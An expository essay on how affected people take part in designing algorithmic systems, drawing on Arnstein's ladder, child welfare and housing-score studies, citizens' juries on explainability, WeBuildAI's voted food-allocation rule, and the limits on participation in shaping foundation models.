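Arnstein calls the lowest two rungs of her ladder of citizen participation non-participation and the next three tokenism, because people on those three can hear and speak but can't make anyone act on what they say. Explaining a decision to people, however well, is on the third rung, which she calls informing.

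Arnstein thinks that informing people can be the most important first step towards participation, but also describes a case in which an explanation ended an argument. In Providence, Rhode Island, elected residents of a neighbourhood that was half black and half white spent an hour discussing where to put six small playgrounds. Several black representatives pointed out that the plan put four in the white district and two in the black one. A city official replied with a long technical account of land costs, which may all have been true but which most of the residents didn't understand, and they approved the plan. Federal observers could see that the budget allowed a fairer plan. An applicant who objects to a refusal and receives a table of attributions is in much the same position as those residents.

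Consultation can mislead those who consult. Surveys kept finding that poor mothers wanted playgrounds most, but Arnstein suspects that the mothers, who didn't know their options, would have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible. Consultation worked better in Denver, where planners had assumed that residents needed consumer education because local shops overcharged them. The residents explained that those shops also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up new credit institutions instead.

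Arnstein admits that the ladder is a simplification. Real programmes might need 150 rungs, and officials differ among themselves in what they want, as do citizens. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein also lists objections to citizen control but ultimately recommends pursuing it.

### What AI projects let people decide

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* reduces scales of participation like Arnstein's to four modes: consult, include, collaborate and own. A lender that consults loan applicants asks for their preferences. If it includes them, they discuss options it has already drawn up. If it collaborates with them, they help create the options. If applicants own the process, they also decide how it runs and what it produces.

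The review applied these modes to 80 research papers on designing AI with participatory methods, and recorded what participants could influence.

| What participants could influence | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| The user interface, such as the explanations of outputs | 80 |
| The system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| The model's type, inputs, objective or thresholds | 8 |
| Whether to use AI at all | 0 |

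The zero is partly a result of the search, which covered papers about designing an AI system and so might have missed projects whose participants had decided against AI. The other figures are harder to explain this way. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects, only 18 met the same people more than once, and three kept community members involved throughout.

These figures are awkward for anyone who designs explanations with affected people, because organisations seem most willing to give those people a say over the interface. Loan applicants, for example, could rewrite the whole refusal letter without changing who gets a loan.

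### Child welfare workshops

Parents have particular reason to care who decides. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Green discusses, scores reports of child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County. Other American agencies use similar models, which typically rely on family demographics other than race and on a family's past contact with child protection. Some also use criminal, health or benefits records. *The Devil is in the Details*, which examines the values built into the Allegheny tool, also calls child welfare the "family regulation system", a name critics use because they think the system often punishes families for being poor instead of supporting them.

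Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*, report on workshops about algorithms of this kind. The 83 participants included families involved with child welfare, agency employees and service providers, according to Toi Āria, which helped run the workshops in 2018. Much of their discomfort with algorithms came from distrust of the existing system. Brown and colleagues recommend more transparency and better communication to make people more comfortable.

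Some participants objected to information even though it was clear. *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services* (Chouldechova, 2020), a set of slides, reports that participants approved of offering young mothers support such as home visits. But they considered it a threat to tell a mother that mothers like her had a one in five chance of losing their child to care, and a bigger threat if the figure was four in five. They were wholly opposed to mentioning a statistical tool. An agency that followed this advice would make its offer kinder, but the mother wouldn't know that a statistical tool had selected her, so she couldn't object to its use.

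Those workshops were a partnership with a child welfare agency that was developing a model, and participants discussed scenarios about particular design choices. In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022), again including Chouldechova, worked independently of any agency and asked whether such models should exist. They held seven online workshops with 35 people, mostly parents whom an agency had investigated and people who worked in child welfare. Some were both. Each workshop had ten minutes on how the models work, then an hour of discussion and 20 minutes of proposing changes.

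Of the 32 people who answered the survey, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, and five agreed. Twenty-six did not trust the agencies to make unbiased decisions, and one did. A mother whose child had gone into foster care said that parents already fighting an agency would now have "to fight this computer system" too. The results don't represent affected families as a whole, because many of the parents joined through one parents' organisation and the study included few people who had grown up in care.

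Some participants interpreted the data in a way that the models' designers probably hadn't considered. A model may treat six earlier cases as a sign that a family is dangerous. One participant, who had been in foster care and now ran a private agency, saw them as six times the system had failed to help. Listing those cases under "risk factors", as the tool in Colorado might, favours the first interpretation over the second, even if the tool's attributions are faithful to the model.

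Participants wanted data on agencies, caseworkers and foster homes, as well as on families. Teachers and some others must report suspected abuse, and participants suggested an algorithm to tell them when a report is unnecessary. Other ideas, such as giving families money directly or abolishing the child welfare system, needed little or no technology. If agencies kept the models, participants wanted strict limits on their use, regular checks for racial bias, and no use of postcodes or demographic data.

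Stapleton and colleagues were free to ask the larger question because no agency was involved, but this also meant that nobody in the workshops could act on the answers. One participant suspected that the models' inventors were behind the study and wanted to prepare for objections. The researchers had already explained that they were independent, but they thought the suspicion reasonable because so much earlier research had helped agencies build such tools.

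### A housing score in comic strips

In *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023) studied a system that a US county had already used for more than two years. The county has enough free housing for fewer than half of the people who need it, so it gives each applicant a score from 1 to 10 and puts high scorers on the waiting lists for its housing programmes. Software uses the applicant's government records to predict how likely each of three events is in the next 12 months if the person stays homeless: more than four emergency room visits, a publicly funded stay in a mental health hospital, and a jail booking.

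Kuo and colleagues interviewed 12 people who were or had been homeless, four county workers and five people from non-profit services. The county's published technical reports on the system were long, and many homeless people have difficulty reading, so the researchers turned the reports into eight short comic strips, one for each stage of development, from choosing the problem to collecting feedback.

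1. The opening panels introduced a choice that the developers had faced, such as what the score should predict.
2. A blank panel asked what the participant would do.
3. The researcher read out anonymous answers from other participants, including some from the other groups.
4. The last panel revealed what the developers had chosen, and the participant commented on it.

Everyone took part alone, so a homeless person could disagree with a county worker without facing them. The strips also had a main character with no particular gender, which let people discuss sensitive subjects without describing their own lives.

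Participants criticised the choice of outcomes most sharply. One service provider thought the score measured what people cost hospitals and other powerful institutions more than the harm people suffered. Several participants knew people who avoided hospitals because staff had treated them badly. Such people have few records, so the system may rate them as low risk. "The lack of engaging in a service is not a lack of need," a county worker said. An explanation of one person's score would not reveal this problem. It could correctly show that a lack of hospital visits had lowered the score, yet leave the reader thinking the person was healthy.

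Participants disagreed about whether to consider race. Some thought it unfair to ignore race when black people face discrimination every day. Others, including a homeless participant who identified as African American, wanted it left out. A few objected to ranking people at all, because everyone needs a home.

The county had once been more open to such comments. According to one service provider, people could discuss the questions in its old assessment form at least once a year. The county held a few information sessions before it introduced the algorithm, but as far as participants could tell, it didn't ask for their views again. Even the county's workers didn't know how the system calculated scores. One said the developers had told a supervisor not to ask "what's in the sausage". Some in the county doubted that people without AI training could say anything useful about it.

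Kuo and colleagues' results answer that doubt well, since none of these criticisms required mathematics. But nobody tested whether the participants' suggestions would make the waiting list fairer.

The study gave participants no authority over the system, but some of them acted on what they had learned. One participant, who had earlier failed to reach anyone by phone, decided to send the county new medical documents. A county worker planned to be more open with people about their scores. Some service providers contacted the county to ask for improvements.

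### Two juries on accuracy and explanation

Organisations can also ask the general public, which suits questions of policy better than questions about one local system. In February 2019, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues ran two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry, which they reported in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021). Each jury had 18 members, chosen from 451 applicants to resemble the population of England. The jurors spent five days questioning expert witnesses and deliberating, and received £500 each.

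Participants voted for one of three systems for each of four kinds of decision. The least accurate system gave a full explanation. The second was as accurate as a human expert and showed which inputs mattered but not how. The third was more accurate than an expert but gave almost no explanation.

| Decision | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | Almost no explanation, most accurate |
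|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching a donor kidney | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the two healthcare cases, jurors cared most about saving lives and not wasting kidneys. In the other two cases, they wanted people to learn from the decision and humans to be able to find bias. Rejected job applicants and refused borrowers can both use an explanation to do better next time. Lending wasn't among the four cases, but the jurors' reasons suggest that a jury might treat it more like recruitment than like medicine.

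One juror compared receiving a kidney to winning the lottery, where you only need to know that you have won. The comparison leaves out patients still waiting for a kidney, who might well want to know why they haven't received one.

The jurors chose among systems that other people had designed, and the options were based on the assumption that a more accurate system must explain less. A juror who wanted both accuracy and explanation couldn't vote for that. Rudin disputes this assumption for data in tables, and van der Veer and colleagues accept that simple models are sometimes just as accurate. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey experiment based on a similar assumption. Participants were told that more accurate AI is often less explainable, and then chose a balance between the two on a slider.

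The choice of witnesses may also have affected the votes. The juries heard from a kidney patient and from someone who supports people after strokes, but the witnesses on recruitment and criminal justice were people who would use such systems, and no rejected job applicant spoke.

Even so, the juries had some influence on policy. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, helped pay for them. The results informed the guidance it produced with the Alan Turing Institute on how organisations should explain AI decisions.

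### When participants build the rule

In *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), participants created the decision rule itself. The researchers worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers carry surplus food from shops and other donors to charities. Its staff matched each donation to a charity by hand, often based on convenience, and 20% of the charities received 70% of the donations. The organisation wanted an algorithm to reduce the workload and distribute food more fairly.

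Twenty-three people began the project, including staff, volunteers, donors and people from the charities, and 15 finished it. They built the rule in four steps.

1. Each person compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in things like distance, local poverty and the date of their last donation. Software worked out from the answers how much weight the person gave each factor.
2. People who wanted more control also wrote their own rule, by giving points to each factor.
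3. Each person looked at both models and chose the one that represented them better. Ten chose the model that the software had learned, and five chose their own rule.
4. For each new donation, everyone's model ranked the charities, and a voting method called the Borda rule combined the rankings.

Under the Borda rule, the option in position k on a voter's list of m options gets m − k points from that voter. With three charities, first place gets two points, second gets one and third gets none.

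Participants also discussed how many votes each group should have. *WeBuildAI* reports that, on average, they gave 46% to the organisation's staff, 24% to the charities, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. These weights can change the outcome. Suppose a donation could go to a nearby pantry, a shelter in a poorer area or a school, and that everyone within a group ranks the three in the same order. The rankings are invented.

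| Group | Votes | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Pantry, shelter, school |
| Charities | 24 | Shelter, school, pantry |
| Volunteers | 19 | Pantry, shelter, school |
| Donors | 11 | Shelter, pantry, school |

The pantry gets 46 × 2 + 19 × 2 + 11 × 1 = 141 points, the shelter 135 and the school 24, so the pantry comes first. If every group had 25 votes, the shelter would win by 150 points to 125.

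The screen that explains each recommendation shows what makes a charity stand out, such as an especially poor area, and how highly each group ranked it. Staff still make the final choice, and the screen lets them see which groups wanted distance to count heavily. A feature attribution would show only that distance had counted heavily.

All the participants said that involving several groups made the algorithm seem fairer. But one volunteer lost some trust in the organisation after discovering that its staff put little weight on poverty and access to food. A designer who measured success by trust would count this as a failure, although the volunteer had learned something true and important. When tested on records of past donations, the algorithm distributed food more evenly than the staff had, without making deliveries less efficient.

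Participants had real power over the weights, which is probably as close to Arnstein's partnership as any of these cases came. But the organisation had already decided that it wanted an algorithm, and the participants gave the most votes to the group that was already in charge. The people who eat the food had no vote, so staff at the charities spoke for them. Lee and colleagues explain that these people rarely know how the food reaches them, and that for privacy reasons the organisation didn't have their contact details. All but one of the participants were white, and the researchers planned to recruit more widely next time.

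### Participation as unpaid work or as cover

*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), by Sloane and colleagues, warns of "participation-washing" and distinguishes between participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Participation as work includes cases where a company trains a model on people's data without asking or paying them. Consultation may be a single focus group. Participation as justice is a long relationship in which a community helps decide whether and how to build the system.

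Researchers in several of these projects paid participants. The housing study gave $60 for a session of nearly two hours, and the food project paid $10 an hour. Arnstein quotes a woman who was tired of surveys because nothing ever came of them, except that the interviewer earned $3 an hour and her own washing didn't get done. Paying participants addresses only part of that complaint, because it doesn't ensure that anything comes of their answers.

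Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, ask who should benefit most from participation. At the lender, a panel of refused applicants might make the letters clearer and reduce complaints. The lender would save money and later applicants would understand their refusals better, but the panel's members might get nothing. Birhane and colleagues also observe that there are no agreed minimum standards for participation, so the lender could call almost anything participatory.

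Officials can also use participation to legitimise decisions they have already made. At a public meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, officials presented a finished proposal to hundreds of residents and asked for a show of hands on each part, beginning with whether people favoured a health clinic, which hardly anyone would oppose. A lender could similarly ask applicants whether they would like clearer letters, and then announce that applicants had helped to design its scoring system.

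### In defence of limited participation

Researchers often know that their participatory projects fall short. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* includes interviews with 12 such researchers. In companies, senior management sets the targets. Academics have to publish quickly, and their funding may end before they have built a relationship with a community. Some people, such as the children a welfare system is meant to protect, can't legally take part. One interviewee pointed out that participants have their own lives and can't be in the office for every decision. Another had participants train models to vote on their behalf because nobody could vote a hundred times a day.

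One interviewee admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time, but thought this was better than nothing. That is true if the organisation can still change its plans. Otherwise, taking part may leave people worse off, because the organisation can now claim their support.

No small group represents everyone. The juries resembled the population, but probably few jurors were waiting for a kidney. The people in the housing study had lived with the problem, but they disagreed about race, and 12 people can't settle such a question for a county. Designers can at least record disagreements, as the food project's screen does by showing each group's ranking separately.

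The argument from expertise also has some force. Participants in the food project gave staff the most votes because staff understood the whole operation. An applicant probably can't say whether several hundred decision trees would predict defaults better than a three-term formula. But a parent can say whether six earlier cases are evidence against a family or against an agency, which statistical training doesn't settle. Meg Young, a researcher on technology governance, argues in a commentary for Tech Policy Press that affected people can also direct developers towards problems that exist in practice.

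Giving affected people more control isn't always the right aim. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* describes four modes of participation without assuming that every project should hand over ownership. Consultation may be enough for wording a letter, but it is a poor way to decide whether to score families for signs of abuse.

### Refusing a system

Affected people sometimes stop a system altogether. In St Paul, Minnesota, parents and teachers organised and blocked an algorithm for predicting which children might get into trouble with the law. In Boston, officials dropped software for setting school hours after residents objected. Its developers had tried to reduce racial disparities but had overlooked other things that mattered to families.

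An explanation can help such a campaign, since people argue better against a system they understand. But it doesn't give them the power to refuse. The service providers who finished the comic strips with serious doubts about the housing score could only write to the county.

Whether a person can go elsewhere also matters. A borrower who dislikes one lender's formula can apply to another, although the second lender may use a similar score. A parent can't choose a different child protection agency, and a homeless person who rejects the county's score may be giving up a home. In those cases, an individual right to refuse does little to help, and people need a way to refuse together. Stapleton and colleagues mention Community Control Over Police Surveillance laws, which require elected representatives to approve surveillance technology before a government can use it.

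Recent work also concentrates on acting before a system causes harm. In *Designing for Proactive Accountability*, Katzman, Green and Dillahunt (2026) argue that the rules for new technology usually come from above and respond only after something has gone wrong, which leaves marginalised communities with little power until then. They drew lessons from Detroit's food sovereignty movement, which wants communities to control their own food supply, and held workshops in which participants used illustrated workbooks to anticipate how new technology might affect that aim. In *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation*, Saxena, Kahn and colleagues (2025) look at the public sector, where residents, unlike a private lender's applicants, can at least vote out the officials who adopt a system.

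### One model with many uses

Each system in these cases has one purpose, but a large language model may write refusal letters for a lender and also summarise medical notes, so it is hard to say whose views should shape it. Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, argue that general models have a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how much say affected people can have.

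The ceiling on participation has two causes. A few companies control most of these models and have little reason to share decisions with communities. Even if a government or a university were in charge, people would still have to discuss the model in the abstract. A teacher can say much more about a tutoring program in a particular classroom than about whether a model should be respectful or state its intentions clearly.

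Suresh and colleagues use this argument to assess what developers have tried. In Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic asked about 1,000 American adults to vote on principles for a model or propose their own. It trained a model on the principles that had wide support and dropped the more divisive ones, such as those on whether to put the individual or the common good first. Participants had no say in the model's data or its uses. In red teaming, outside experts look for a model's weaknesses, but the developers decide what to do about them. Suresh and colleagues rate both as somewhere between consulting people and including them.

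They propose that people take part at two further levels, closer to how organisations use a model. The model itself is the foundation. Above it, a "subfloor" serves one field, such as healthcare, with shared data, tests and rules. The "surface" is a particular tool in a particular place. For example, patient groups could pool recordings of different accents and dialects to improve software that transcribes medical appointments, so no clinic would have to collect them all itself. Each clinic's patients and staff could then accept or refuse the software.

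Suresh and colleagues apply the same scheme to financial services. If a lender used a language model to write letters explaining why it refused loans, consumer groups could build a shared set of test applications to check whether the letters gave the true reasons. Small lenders couldn't easily afford such tests alone. The lender's own applicants could decide whether a model should write the letters at all, and they wouldn't need views on language models in general to do so.

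These examples are hypothetical, although the researchers based them on existing uses and consulted an expert in each field. Faults in the foundation model also affect the subfloor built on it. If a model's account of its own decision is unreliable, consumer groups can show that, but only the developer can retrain the model. In journalism, Suresh and colleagues suggest that newsrooms and writers could bargain collectively with developers, because they own text that the developers want. Refused borrowers have nothing similar to withhold, but the lender can take its business elsewhere, so applicants may have to persuade the lender before they can influence the developer.
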